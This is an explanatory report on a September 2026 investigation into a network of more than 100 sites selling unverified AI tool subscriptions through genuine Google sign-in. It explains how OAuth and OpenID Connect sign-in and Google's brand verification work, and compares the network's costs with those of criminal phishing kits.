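# The fake AI subscription sites that used genuine Google sign-in, reported in September 2026

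## What did the researchers find?

In September 2026 the security company Malwarebytes reported a network of more than 100 websites selling subscriptions to AI tools and other software. Some of the sites used the names of existing products, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while others used brand names with no public history. Visitors signed in through Google's real login page and then saw a list of paid plans.

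On 21 September, Stefan Dasic of Malwarebytes reported that the sites had identical underlying files and closely related developer email addresses, and inferred that a single operator or a close-knit group was behind them. Dasic (2026), *安価なツールキットを使って2,000ドルのAIサブスクリプションを販売する偽サイト* (roughly, "Fake sites selling $2,000 AI subscriptions with a cheap toolkit"), is from Malwarebytes' Japanese edition, an AI translation of Dasic's English text. *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* (Markovic, 2026), a short English article published a day later on the trade news site Help Net Security, summarised the investigation and quoted from it.

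Nearly everything outsiders know about the network comes from this one investigation. As of 20 November 2026, Dasic's author page at Malwarebytes had teasers for later reports on other schemes, including fake GTA 6 codes, lookalike Amazon job sites and Halloween photo tools with little information about their owners. None of those teasers mentioned the subscription network.

### Subscriptions, domains and padlocks

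An online software subscription is a recurring payment, usually monthly or yearly, to use a program that typically runs on the provider's computers. The customer opens an account and enters a card number, and the provider charges the card each period until the customer cancels. Many AI tools also use credits, which are prepaid units that the customer spends on each picture, transcript or answer. Often the customer installs nothing and has only an account and the provider's promise that the service exists and will keep running, so it matters who the provider is.

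The main clue to who owns a website is its domain, the name in the browser's address bar, which is typically a company's or product's name followed by an ending such as "com" or "org". Firms called registrars rent almost any unused domain to almost anybody for a yearly fee, generally without asking whether the customer has a right to the words in it. A product's name in the address is therefore weak evidence that the product's maker owns the site.

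Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* describes a site that impersonated Malwarebytes itself. The site's owner used a domain that put the word "install" before the company's name, and copied a genuine Malwarebytes site, including its logo and layout. The article also reports that people had registered about 19,000 domains to impersonate major retail brands, and that nearly 3,000 of these already hosted phishing pages or fraudulent shops.

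The network's sites also had secure connections, which many browsers have long marked with a padlock beside the address. The padlock means that the browser and the site encrypt what passes between them, so a stranger on the same café network can't read a card number on its way. As Dasic points out, encryption protects the traffic but doesn't show that a site's owner can be trusted. To get the certificate needed for encryption, an owner normally has to prove only that they control the domain, and some issuers charge nothing for it. An impostor who has rented a lookalike domain does control it, and so can get a certificate.

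Phishing means tricking someone into giving passwords, codes or card details to an impostor. Four days before Dasic's report, *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an ordinary case, in which an email presented an invented ChatGPT bill for $23.80. Its link led through a Google address to a copy of OpenAI's login page built to capture whatever the reader typed.

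Malwarebytes' *These convincing copyright notices are designed to steal Google logins* describes a more elaborate version that targets people who publish extensions for Google's Chrome browser. The victim enters an extension's ID on what looks like an official Google page. The page then shows real details of the extension next to a made-up complaint number and a countdown clock. To appeal in time, the victim has to "sign in with Google" in a window that the scammer controls.

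Both of these schemes rely on a deceptive login page. The network that Dasic found used Google's own login page, and the doubtful part was the business that users dealt with before and after signing in.

### Borrowed names and unfamiliar ones

The sites fall into two groups, and the word "fake" suits one of them much better than the other.

The first group is imitation sites, which use the names of existing products. Dasic lists sites using the names GPT-6 Astra, DaVinci Resolve, PixAI and OpenCut, and one using the name of Omegle, which no longer exists.

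GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the most topical of these. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported on 4 September that OpenAI was releasing the model despite its own warnings, about a month after the model had triggered a pause over safety protocols. By the time Dasic's report came out seventeen days later, somebody had a GPT-6 Astra site online with three priced plans. A name that new probably suits an impostor, since many people want the product and few of them have seen the page where the real company offers it.

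PixAI, which generates anime pictures, is also an AI product. DaVinci Resolve and OpenCut are video editors (DaVinci Resolve has some AI features, but people get it to edit video). Omegle let strangers chat by text and video until it shut down in 2023, and the site that Dasic found under its name offered the same thing. So three of the five borrowed names belong to products that most people would not call AI tools, although "AI" does fit most of the network's marketing.

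Omegle closed in 2023, so the site imitating it drew no customers away from a working original. By contrast, a person who pays on the imitation GPT-6 Astra site could have paid OpenAI instead. The imitation Omegle site could still mislead people who remembered the name but had missed the news of the closure. They would have no live official site to compare it with.

The second group, the unfamiliar-brand sites, sold under names with no verifiable history or operator. Across the network, Dasic found sites offering voice-cloning tools, video editors, study apps and general AI assistants. One site, VoicesCloning, advertised that it could copy a voice from a ten-second recording, which may be true. The problem with unfamiliar-brand sites, according to Malwarebytes as quoted by Markovic, is that "it is difficult to establish who is selling the subscription".

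That is a weaker charge than imitation. A site that falsely presents itself as DaVinci Resolve misleads its visitors about a plain fact, whereas VoicesCloning may be a swindle or a thin but working product from a very small seller who didn't write an "about" page. Dasic's picture captions describe the PixAI, GPT-6 Astra, DaVinci Resolve and OpenCut sites as fake, but describe VoicesCloning only by what it advertises. The headline describes all the sites as fake.

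### A visit, step by step

Visitors first see a landing page that, according to Dasic, doesn't look suspicious at first glance. The design is professional, and the text is written with the confidence people expect from an established software company.

Clumsy layout and bad spelling used to give many scams away, so good design was some evidence that a company was serious. It is weaker evidence now that a polished page costs so little. In the same month, Markovic (2026) reported in *Scammers leave AI fingerprints all over fake antivirus renewal page* that scammers were using AI to build fake renewal pages for the antivirus program Avast, convincing enough to avoid the usual warning signs. Dasic's sites instead used the design of a commercial starter kit (ready-made website code with accounts, billing and storage, to which the buyer adds a brand and a product), but in both cases visitors could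 not rely on a site's appearance to spot the scam.

Further down the landing page, some sites displayed performance comparisons, star ratings and exact numbers of users. A study site called Astra AI advertised more than 12 million students. This is a different site from the imitation GPT-6 Astra one, and Dasic's caption does not call it fake. Another site listed well-known companies as customers, but Dasic found no evidence that they had any connection with it.

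A website's owner can post any rating, customer count, testimonial or test result without outside approval. A figure of 12 million might be accurate, but a visitor has to check it somewhere other than the page itself. Dasic advises against treating any of these figures as independent evidence that a product is real or widely used.

On the sites that Dasic examined, the controls on the landing page didn't work until the visitor signed in. A page for a video editor, for example, might show what looked like the start of an editor, but clicking on it would bring up a request to sign in. The "sign in" and "get started" buttons led to Google's genuine login page, where the sites requested the visitor's name, email address and profile picture.

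After signing in, visitors saw a pricing page instead of the advertised tool. The account area had paid plans, usage credits and a payment history, like that of a working subscription service. Dasic found no way on any of the examined sites to try the product before paying for it.

The order of these steps probably matters, because visitors see the price only after they have gone through a familiar Google screen and made an account. By then, paying can feel like the last step of a process they have already started. Dasic did not measure how visitors behave, so this effect is a guess. The order is also not evidence of anyone's intentions, since many honest companies show the price after sign-up.

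Dasic concedes that many legitimate services also require payment before use, so the lack of a trial does not by itself make a site unsafe. The complaint is that buyers have too little reliable information about the company taking their money, and no independent reviews or official product listings to check the page against.

The sites that imitate known products are more plainly deceptive than those with unfamiliar brands, but they are also easier to catch. Somebody who doubts the imitation DaVinci Resolve site can look up the real product, find its maker, and see that the addresses differ. With an unfamiliar brand such as VoicesCloning, they may find nothing to compare the site with.

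According to Markovic, the sites usually gave no company name or business address to show who owned them. The only contact was typically an email address on the site's own domain, so a customer who doubted the site could only ask the people running it. A customer who wanted a refund might not know whom to ask.

Several sites also had visitors upload documents, recordings or other files for the advertised tool to process, and Markovic notes that they did so before offering any way to try the product. Ordinary transcription and study services need uploads too, but visitors to these sites could not tell who would hold their files. That may matter little for a lecture recording, but it could matter a great deal for a work contract or a sample of someone's voice, which a refund would not bring back.

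### What the plans cost

Prices ran from under $10 a month to more than $2,000 a year. The cheapest plan would cost less than $120 over a full year, so the most expensive cost at least sixteen times as much.

Dasic shows a complete price list only for the imitation GPT-6 Astra site. Its plans cost $89, $169 and $249 a month, or $1,068, $2,028 and $2,988 over twelve months at those rates.

The coverage is slightly inconsistent about what the subscriptions are worth. Markovic first values them at "up to $2,000 a year", but later in the article gives the top of the range as more than $2,000, which agrees with Dasic's text. The figure in Malwarebytes' own headline is a flat $2,000. "More than" is correct because, by those sums, two of the three GPT-6 Astra plans cost over $2,000 a year, and the most expensive costs nearly $3,000.

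The top plan on the imitation GPT-6 Astra site costs $249 a month, which is also the one-off price of the starter kit behind the whole network. Nothing suggests that the match is more than chance, but it means that one customer's first payment for that plan would cover the cost of the kit.

These are all advertised prices, which are not evidence that anyone paid them. The network's income can't be estimated by multiplying them by the number of sites.

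Malwarebytes reported that the sites it examined "did not use fake password forms or push malware downloads", two things people expect from a scam site. Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by stealing files or spying on the user. Dasic may not have examined all of the hundred or so sites, and the finding describes them only as they were in September 2026, since an owner can change a website in minutes.

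The genuine Google sign-in makes the sites harder to judge. The usual advice against phishing is to check the address bar before typing a password, and to stop if the login page is not really Google's. A careful visitor to one of these sites would have seen Google's real address and correctly concluded that it was safe to enter the password there. The same visitor could still have gone on to pay an unknown seller $249 a month for a product called GPT-6 Astra.

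## What does a genuine Google sign-in prove?

A genuine Google sign-in proves to a website that a visitor controls a particular Google account. The visitor types their password on Google's page, so the website doesn't receive it. But the visitor learns very little from the sign-in about who runs the website, and nothing about whether the product on sale exists or works.

The network's sites used Google's real login page, but other scams use a fake one. *Fake Amazon Music x YouTube deal lures creators* (Dasic, October 2026) describes a "creator portal" that used people's own YouTube videos and viewing figures to steal their Google logins. Visitors to the subscription sites didn't face that danger, but they did give the sites some information about themselves.

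### How the sign-in works

The "Sign in with Google" button uses two standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a site limited access to an account on another service without sharing the password. For example, a scheduling app can use it to read someone's Google Calendar. OAuth 2.0 deals only with access, so a site that can read a calendar doesn't necessarily know whose it is. OpenID Connect is a layer on top of OAuth 2.0 that identifies the user to the site.

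Suppose a developer has built a study app called PaperLark (an invented name) at paperlark.example, and a student called Maria wants an account. The steps below follow Google's developer guide, *OpenID Connect*.

Before Maria arrives, the developer registers PaperLark with Google. The developer opens a project in Google's Cloud Console, a control panel for developers, and gets a client ID and a client secret. The client ID is a public label for the app, and the client secret works like a password between the app's server and Google. The developer also registers a redirect address, the page where Google will send people after they sign in. The guide's instructions for these steps don't require the developer to show that a real business is behind the app.

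When Maria clicks the button, PaperLark sends her browser to Google with a short request attached. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
client_id      paperlark-4471
response_type  code
scope          openid email profile
redirect_uri   paperlark.example/welcome
state          k7Qx20vTzRw94
```

The client ID identifies the app to Google, and the app uses the second line to request a code in reply. A scope is a named permission. Here the app uses "openid" to ask Google to identify the user, "email" to request her email address, and "profile" to request details such as her name and picture.

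The last two lines are there for safety. Google rejects the request unless the redirect address exactly matches one that the developer registered. Without that rule, a stranger could copy PaperLark's client ID and have Google send the reply somewhere else. The "state" is a random string that PaperLark makes up for this visit and checks when Maria comes back, so it can reject a forged reply.

Maria is now on Google's page, where she enters her password if she isn't already signed in. She then sees the consent screen, where Google shows which app is asking for which data. She may not see this screen on later visits, because Google requires new consent only when an app asks for something she hasn't already approved.

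If Maria agrees, Google sends her browser back to PaperLark with a single-use code. PaperLark's server sends the code to Google together with the client secret, so a thief who intercepted only the code could not use it. Google then sends the server two tokens. The access token lets the server fetch data within the scopes that Maria approved. The identity token contains facts about Maria and carries Google's digital signature so that the server can detect tampering.

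Once PaperLark has decoded it, Maria's identity token might contain the following:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | accounts.google.com | Google issued the token |
| aud | paperlark-4471 | The token is meant for PaperLark |
| sub | 108245009177360125534 | A permanent number for Maria's Google account |
| email | maria@example.com | Her email address |
| email_verified | true | The address has passed a check |
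| name | Maria Lopez | Her full name |
| picture | a link to an image | Her profile picture |
| iat | 12:00 on 21 September 2026 | When Google issued the token |
| exp | 13:00 on 21 September 2026 | When PaperLark must stop accepting it |

(Real tokens give the two times as a count of seconds since the start of 1970.)

PaperLark then looks for Maria's account number in its own database. If the number is new, Google's guide suggests sending her to a sign-up page, or perhaps registering her automatically with the details from the token. PaperLark alone decides what she sees next, and the network's sites showed a price list.

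### What each side learns

PaperLark now has Maria's name, email address and picture, although Google warns developers in its technical reference that the name and picture may be missing. It also has the account number in the "sub" field. Google never changes this number or assigns it to anyone else, so the site can recognise Maria years later, even if she has changed her email address.

If Maria's employer or school provides her Google account, the token can also include that organisation's domain. PaperLark would then probably know where she works or studies.

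PaperLark doesn't have her password, and with these scopes it can't open her Gmail or her files in Google Drive. An app can also ask for a refresh token, which lets it keep fetching data while the user is away, but PaperLark could only use it to fetch the same few profile details again.

Dasic found that the network's sites he examined didn't ask for access to Gmail or Drive either. Requests for broader access are much more dangerous. Earlier in September, *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an FBI warning that approving a request on a permission screen could give hackers access to a victim's entire account. In this kind of attack, known as consent phishing, the screen can be as genuine as the one Maria saw, but the app asks for far more access.

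Maria has learned less than PaperLark has. She knows that Google handled her login, and the consent screen has shown her which data the app is requesting. She also has some assurance that her details went to the people who registered the app, because Google sends its reply only to an address they registered. But she doesn't know who those people are.

This imbalance comes from the purpose of the standard, OpenID Connect. According to its specification, the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, it lets sites "verify the identity of the End-User". Maria is the end user, so the standard identifies her to PaperLark, but she has to find out who PaperLark is some other way. Markovic likewise says of the subscription sites that a genuine Google sign-in confirms only that Google handled the login, not that the product is legitimate.

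### Why a small request gets little review

Google reviews some apps before the public can use them fully. How closely it reviews an app depends partly on the scopes the app requests, which Google classifies as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted.

The scopes for an ordinary Google sign-in are non-sensitive. According to Google's *Sensitive scope verification*, the developer's control panel already has them filled in. An app that requests only these scopes doesn't need Google to review its access to data.

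Sensitive scopes include permission to read events in Google Calendar, add a contact to Google Contacts or delete a YouTube video. Google has to review the app before any account can grant such a permission, and the review can take up to ten days. The developer must justify each scope in writing, explain why a narrower one wouldn't be enough, and supply a video that shows a user giving consent and the app using the data.

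Restricted scopes cover some of the most private data, such as the contents of Gmail messages. Apps that request them also need Google's review, and Google can require an independent security assessment if an app's servers store or transmit that data.

Google doesn't require review for some apps with very limited audiences, such as an app used only by its developer or by a few people the developer knows personally. A subscription site open to anyone doesn't qualify for that exception.

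The network's sites requested only ordinary sign-in details, so they avoided the stricter reviews. If the imitation GPT-6 Astra site had asked to read its visitors' calendars, its owner would have had to pass Google's check of the app's branding, justify the request in writing and film the app working. The filming would have been difficult because visitors found no working tool after they signed in.

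The small request greatly limits what the site can do with the visitor's Google account, but it also means that Google has looked less closely at the app. A visitor can't tell from the request whether the developer is honest. Google's rules require developers to ask for the least data their app needs, so an honest study app would make the same request as a dishonest one.

### What brand verification checks

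Brand verification is Google's check of an app's name, logo and domain. A public app needs it to show its name or logo on the consent screen. Without it, users see only the app's domain, according to Google's *Manage OAuth App Branding*.

To get the name "PaperLark" onto the consent screen, the developer would first have to prove control of paperlark.example through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. The home page would have to be on that domain and viewable without signing in. It would also have to identify the app and describe what it does, so a bare login page would fail. PaperLark would need a privacy policy on the same domain that explains how it uses data from Google.

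Google also compares the name the developer entered with the name on the home page, and it tells developers not to choose names that people might confuse with its own brands or those of other organisations.

According to Google's *Submit for brand verification*, the automated review typically takes a few minutes. If it is inconclusive, a manual review may follow, which usually takes two or three business days.

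The listed steps don't require company registration papers, a street address or evidence that the product works. A verified name therefore shows only that the app's developer controls a domain and uses the same name there.

The operator of a site with an unfamiliar brand could pass Google's verification without lying. The operator of VoicesCloning, for instance, could prove control of the domain, describe a voice-cloning tool on the home page and publish a privacy policy. Google would be right to verify the name, but a buyer who saw it on the consent screen would still not know whether the tool worked or who would handle a refund.

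An imitation site can also meet most of the requirements. If its owner enters "GPT-6 Astra" on Google's form and puts the same name at the top of the home page, the names match. The owner controls the domain, and a landing page that advertises an AI assistant describes what the app is supposed to do. However, the rule against confusing names should stop the app.

Google's documents do not make clear how well that rule protects other companies. The help page's examples of unacceptable names, such as "YouTube" and "Gmail for Android", all involve Google's own products. In separate guidance for developers whose apps have failed the check, Google mentions impersonation of other brands and organisations, but in a passage about logos. In the passage about names, Google tells developers to choose a name that uniquely identifies their brand, and specifically rules out only its own product names.

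A computer can easily compare an app's name with a list of Google's own products, but it is probably harder to recognize the name of a model that another company released less than three weeks earlier.

### Did Google verify an app called GPT-6 Astra?

Dasic's report includes a picture of a consent screen from the network. The caption describes GPT-6 Astra requesting a name, an email address and a profile picture.

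That is puzzling, because Google's help page says an app's name appears only after brand verification, and an app that a stranger had named after OpenAI's model should have failed that check. There are at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is that the app passed Google's review. The imitation site could have met the requirements described above for the domain, home page and matching name, and an automated review would easily have fitted into the seventeen days between the news of the model's release and Dasic's report. In that case, Google would have missed or misjudged the borrowed name.

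The owner probably couldn't have verified a harmless name and then changed it to "GPT-6 Astra". Google keeps an app's published branding separate from the developer's draft, and users don't see a new name until it has passed verification too. So if the consent screen showed a verified name, "GPT-6 Astra" itself must have passed verification.

An app can fail brand verification repeatedly. In August 2026 the developer of an app called Pairwave complained on a Google developer forum, in a post titled *Brand verification*, that Google had rejected the app four times. After the latest review, the only remaining objection was that the name on the consent screen didn't match the name on the home page. The developer listed the places where the home page used the name "Pairwave", including its title and main heading.

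The developer's server records showed that Google fetched the home page and the privacy policy within the same second, and the rejection arrived minutes later. According to a later message in the thread, Google got in touch after a few days and solved the problem. The case suggests that an honest developer can fail the check because of mismatched names, but it doesn't show how Google treats a borrowed name that matches perfectly.

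The same post supports a second explanation, that the caption paraphrases a domain. Pairwave had not passed verification, and its consent screen showed the domain willowyrd.com instead of the app's name, as Google's help page says it should. Surprisingly, the domain appeared beside the label "App name", with the developer's support address below it.

Markovic's article repeats Malwarebytes' advice to compare the application name on the consent screen with the brand on the site. This advice seems to imply that the screen shows a name, but on Pairwave's screen the "app name" was a domain. If the imitation site's domain contained the words "GPT-6 Astra" in some form, a caption writer could easily have rewritten it as the product's name. Dasic's other captions already use that name for the site.

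A third explanation is that Google's rule doesn't apply in every case. Pairwave's developer found one exception, when the redirect address was 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses for itself. The consent screen then showed "Pairwave", but with the app's public address it showed the domain. The developer used the same client ID and settings both times, so the redirect address was the only known difference.

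The developer concluded that Google takes the displayed name from a list of domains registered for the app, and that it uses the name in the settings for 127.0.0.1 because that address can't go on the list. This is one person's inference from two screens, but it fits both.

That exception almost certainly doesn't explain the GPT-6 Astra screen, because the network's visitors came back to a working pricing page. Developers use 127.0.0.1 to test an app on their own machine. If a public site used it as the redirect address, each visitor's browser would try to load the next page from the visitor's own computer and normally find nothing there.

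Google also exempts some other apps from verification, but those exemptions don't fit well either. An app in testing is available only to people the developer has listed, and an internal app only to members of one organisation. Google could still have an undocumented exception. Its OpenID Connect guide says that the consent screen shows the product's name and logo, and the guide doesn't mention verification at that point, so Google's pages are not entirely consistent.

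The caption could therefore refer to either a verified name or a paraphrased domain, and there is little to support an exception to the rule. A paraphrase seems somewhat more likely because it requires no mistake by Google and no extra work by the operator, and Pairwave's screen shows that an unverified app can produce something very similar. However, the caption's plain meaning is that the screen displayed the product's name.

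The screenshot is better evidence than the caption. If the line for the app's name ends in "com" or another domain ending, the app was probably unverified. If it shows only "GPT-6 Astra", Google most likely verified the name, against its own rule.

If the screen showed a verified name, an impostor had passed the check. If it showed a domain, Google had followed its stated rule, but the rule gave visitors little warning, because a rented domain can contain another company's product name. The screen would not be evidence of a connection with OpenAI in either case.

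### Why a free email address is only a warning

The consent screen also shows a contact address for the developer. Markovic reports that several of the addresses on the sites Malwarebytes examined were free webmail addresses with no connection to the brand on the page. Malwarebytes said this raises questions when a service claims millions of users, but added that "a free email address is not proof of wrongdoing".

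Google's rules help explain why an honest developer might show a Gmail address for support. This must be either the address the developer used to sign in to the console or that of a Google Group the developer manages. For someone who works alone and signs in with a personal Gmail account, the Gmail address is the obvious choice.

Showing a different address takes more effort. The developer can sign in with an account from Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations, or create a new Google account with an existing non-Gmail address, give that account a role in the project and sign in again with it. A student with a hobby project might reasonably not bother. Many honest small apps probably show a webmail address, so a webmail address is a poor sign that an app is dishonest.

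The address matters more when it conflicts with what the site claims to be. An established software company normally gives its staff addresses on its own domain, so it would have no obvious reason to put a free one on its consent screen. A free webmail address would be hard to explain on a site presented as the official home of GPT-6 Astra, but unremarkable on one openly presented as one person's voice-cloning experiment.

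An address on the site's own domain isn't much comfort either, since anyone who controls a domain can create email addresses on it.

### What someone can do with a name and an email address

Suppose a visitor signs in on the imitation GPT-6 Astra site, sees the price list and leaves. The operator can't use the details from Google to log in to the visitor's account, read private files or charge a card. But the operator now has the email address of someone who wanted that product.

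An email address is enough for a phishing attempt. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign of emails that appeared to come from ChatGPT and told people to update the payment method for their ChatGPT Plus subscription within seven days or go back to the free plan. Microsoft saw the campaign deliver as many as 100,000 of these emails in one day, to people in Switzerland, Austria and South Africa.

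That account doesn't connect the campaign to the subscription sites, but it shows what someone can attempt with little more than a list of email addresses. Emails on that scale probably reach many people who have never paid for ChatGPT and have no reason to worry about a payment.

Whoever held a list from an imitation site could write more convincing emails. They would know Maria's full name, when she had signed in and that she had tried to buy GPT-6 Astra, and perhaps also the domain of her employer or university. An email a week later about a problem with her GPT-6 Astra account would seem much more believable to her than to a random recipient.

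The operator might also sell the list or combine it with others. If one operator runs the whole network, as Dasic suspects, a person who signs in to a study site and a voice-cloning site has told the same operator about both interests. The operator could match the two records using either the email address or the permanent account number.

Google's rules require developers to use data from Google only as their published privacy policy allows, and to disclose any sharing in that policy. However, once the details are in a developer's own database, the sign-in system cannot technically stop the developer from selling them.

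The larger losses depend on what the visitor does after signing in. Google doesn't give the site card details or recordings, so the site gets them only if the visitor enters or uploads them. Someone who left at the price list has probably lost some privacy and may get more unwanted email, but has no subscription to cancel.

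## How could a $249 kit produce more than 100 sites?

A website kit consists of code files, which a buyer can easily copy. The first site takes money and setup, but another may need only a new domain, design and product description. Dasic suggests the network may have grown so large this way.

### What the kit supplies

The starter kit is a lawful product for launching online services. Malwarebytes does not name it or accuse its seller of wrongdoing. The seller charges a one-time fee of $249 and about $2 for each extra template, and advertises that customers can launch a product within an hour.

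Such kits exist because most subscription services need the same basic parts. Suppose someone has written a program that turns lecture recordings into notes. Before they can sell it, they need a way for customers to open accounts, pay every month and upload recordings. Writing these parts from scratch could take weeks, and little of that work is specific to lecture notes.

Dasic lists accounts, billing, file storage and administration tools among the kit's contents. In a typical kit, the account system records who each customer is and which plan they have. Billing displays the plans and connects to a payment company, and file storage holds customers' uploads. The administration tools let the owner look up customers and change their accounts.

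The buyer adds a brand and a product, such as a voice cloner, but the site's sign-up page, price list and checkout work without the product. Consistent with this, visitors to the network's sites found a working account area but no tool they could try, though some sites may have had one for people who paid. The kit would also let a site accept documents and recordings before its owner had a way to process them.

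Dasic points out that the shared kit explains why apparently unrelated services had identical checkout pages and account settings, even though their colours, fonts and product names differed.

An owner could turn a study app into a video editor by copying the files, applying another template, rewriting the landing page and attaching a new domain. If the study app never had a working tool, the owner wouldn't need to build a working editor. An honest developer could copy the files just as quickly but would then have to build the editor.

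### What the owners forgot to remove

A kit usually comes with sample content to show buyers how a finished site will look. Buyers are supposed to replace it with their own, but several of the network's sites still had sample content on them.

Dasic found the kit's brand name, advertising banners and generic menu items, along with testimonials from people and companies that plainly had nothing to do with the service. One site presented the kit's sample list of companies as its customers. On another, the name of a paid plan still contained the word "boilerplate", a programmer's term for reusable starter code.

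A serious seller would probably check the plan names before almost anything else, because customers have to choose between them. The "boilerplate" plan suggests that whoever set up that site worked fast and didn't read the price page afterwards. It isn't good evidence of fraud, since a student launching a first app could make the same mistake.

The testimonials and the customer list are more serious. A visitor who reads praise on a page for a study app will assume the praise is about that app. Even if the owner left it there by accident, it misleads people deciding whether to pay.

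A more careful owner could have removed all of this in an afternoon. The site would then have had only its underlying files in common with the other sites, and ordinary visitors don't look at those.

### What 100 sites would cost

Dasic's prices allow a rough calculation, but only as an illustration. The kit's licence terms are unknown, and so is the network's revenue.

If one licence covers any number of sites and the operator buys a new template for every site after the first, 100 sites cost $447, or about $4.50 each. That total is $249 for the kit and $198 for 99 templates. If each site needs its own licence, 100 licences cost $24,900.

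The operator also needs domains. If each domain costs $10 a year, 100 would cost $1,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the code under the first assumption.

The table shows how many monthly payments would cover each total. The two prices are for the cheapest and most expensive plans on the imitation GPT-6 Astra site.

| Assumption | Cost of 100 sites | Payments needed at $89 | Payments needed at $249 |
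|---|---|---|---|
| One licence and 99 extra templates | $447 | 6 | 2 |
| The same, with domains | $1,447 | 17 | 6 |
| One licence per site | $24,900 | 280 | 100 |
| The same, with domains | $25,900 | 292 | 105 |

If the operator bought a single licence, two customers on the $249 plan would pay for the whole network's code in their first month. Even if every site had its own licence, one $249 payment per site, or about three $89 payments, would cover it.

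Subscriptions also renew, so a customer who forgot about the $89 monthly plan for a year would pay $1,068. Twenty-four such customers would cover 100 licences at $249 each.

But many sites charged much less. At $9 a month, near the bottom of the range, recovering $447 would take 50 payments and recovering $24,900 would take 2,767. So the more expensive assumption starts to matter if most of the network's customers chose cheap plans, or if there were very few customers.

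One person could launch 100 sites in two and a half 40-hour weeks if each took the advertised hour. That figure is a sales claim, and it presumably applies to a customer who already has a product to sell. An operator copying an earlier site, with no product to install, might be faster.

### What the calculation leaves out

The totals above don't include hosting, card fees, refunds or the cost of attracting visitors. They also leave out the right to accept card payments, which may be the hardest part to get.

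A business normally needs a merchant account, or an equivalent from a payment company, to charge cards. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025) examines fake shops that take payment for goods that don't exist. It describes domains and merchant accounts as the two core requirements for a network of these shops, and says merchant accounts are costly to acquire.

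The operators of those shops plan for losing both domains and merchant accounts. They often keep spare domains ready for when a site goes down, and they move merchant accounts between sites so that no account stays tied to one site for long.

Nobody has shown that the subscription network works this way. But its operator would have needed some way to take payments, and a $249 kit can't supply a payment company's approval. So the network probably cost well over $447.

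Cheap code still lets an operator try more brands. If another site costs about $12 for a template and a domain, the operator loses little when it attracts nobody. They can put up sites for an anime generator, a video editor and a defunct chat service, and keep whichever ones sell. This may be why the network's brands are such an odd mixture, although Dasic doesn't report how anyone chose them.

### Fake-shop networks are far larger

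One hundred sites is a small number for online fraud. According to the website ScamWatchHQ, which summarises other researchers' findings, Malwarebytes also mapped a cluster of more than 20,000 fake shops. ScamWatchHQ gives larger figures for two other operations. FraudWear had over 30,000 stores that imitated more than 350 fashion brands, and BogusBazaar had processed over a million orders across 75,000 domains since 2021.

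A million orders across 75,000 domains is about 13 per domain. If those second-hand figures are right, a network can take many orders even when the typical site sells almost nothing.

ScamWatchHQ describes a franchise system behind such operations, in which a core team runs the servers, payment processing and templates, and other people use them to open individual shops. When one shop closes, another can replace it within hours. The subscription network's operator could buy much of the same software openly but still had to arrange the payments.

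Smaller networks also appear for particular seasons. DigiCert (2025) summarised an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which found more than 2,000 fake shops set up for the Black Friday and Christmas sales. Some had addresses that misspelt Amazon's name, while others added a reassuring word to a brand name, as in "samsungsafe".

Registering that many domain names isn't difficult, because some registrars sell them in bulk. In Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), 37% of the domains used for phishing were registered in bulk. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counts 732,837 different domains reported for phishing between February and April 2026, more than 7,300 times as many as a network of 100 sites would use. The subscription sites weren't phishing sites and don't belong in that count, but its size suggests that 100 new domains would attract little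 attention.

### Kits made for crime

Criminals can also buy kits designed for fraud. Malwarebytes' *New turnkey kit makes it easy for anyone to become a scammer* (2026) describes one that a seller known as "xrep" offered on a cybercrime forum for $500, about twice the price of the lawful starter kit.

The $500 buys a site that runs a fake sale of a Tesla-branded cryptocurrency, aimed at users of the social network X. A visitor enters their X username, and the site fetches their real profile picture and invents an allocation of tokens for them. It then offers a 15% bonus for connecting a cryptocurrency wallet. To connect it, the visitor must type the wallet's 12-word recovery phrase, which is all a thief needs to empty the wallet. The site also invites people to buy more of the non-existent tokens by sending cryptocurrency directly to the scammer.

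This kit also has an administration area, where the scammer can read the stolen phrases, check which wallets are worth emptying and increase a victim's fake balance to encourage another payment.

BlueKit is a subscription phishing service that first appeared on a cybercrime forum in April 2026. Its customers get copies of well-known login pages and tools for running the sites and collecting what victims type. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) reported at the end of April that the service advertised more than 40 templates. By September it offered pages for 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026).

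CloudSEK examined the service and listed 87 kits, including one for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Customers subscribe for 7, 14 or 30 days and pay only in cryptocurrency. Resellers can rebrand the service, much as buyers of the starter kit rebrand theirs.

BlueKit has an AI assistant, but it was not very impressive when Varonis tried it. Varonis asked for a phishing campaign aimed at a company's head of security and got a usable outline, but many of the links and other details were placeholders that a criminal would have to fill in. Varonis could use only the default model, so the other models on the menu might have done better.

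Both criminal kits contain functions that an honest business would never need, such as a page for stolen recovery phrases. The starter kit has no such functions, which probably makes sites built with it harder to block. A security company can safely block any BlueKit page it recognises, but blocking every site with the starter kit's files would also block the kit's honest customers.

### AI website builders

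An AI website builder produces a site's pages from a description in ordinary words or a picture of an existing site. In *VibeScams*, Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) looked at 40 of these builders for the security company Gen. Paid plans ranged from $0.50 to $500 a month, and many builders had free versions.

The researchers used free versions to make imitations of TikTok and of the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Binance, with instructions written by an AI. The results looked fairly convincing, but they were only designs. A working scam would also need functions behind the page, such as a way to collect passwords. Paid plans often include these, and a criminal could also have another AI write the missing code.

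So a free AI-built page and the $249 starter kit solve different problems. The AI builder can quickly produce a page that looks like Coinbase, whereas the kit provides the accounts and billing that a subscription business needs. Somebody could easily use both. (Some AI builders sell lifetime access for $249, the same price as the starter kit, but nothing connects those offers with the network.)

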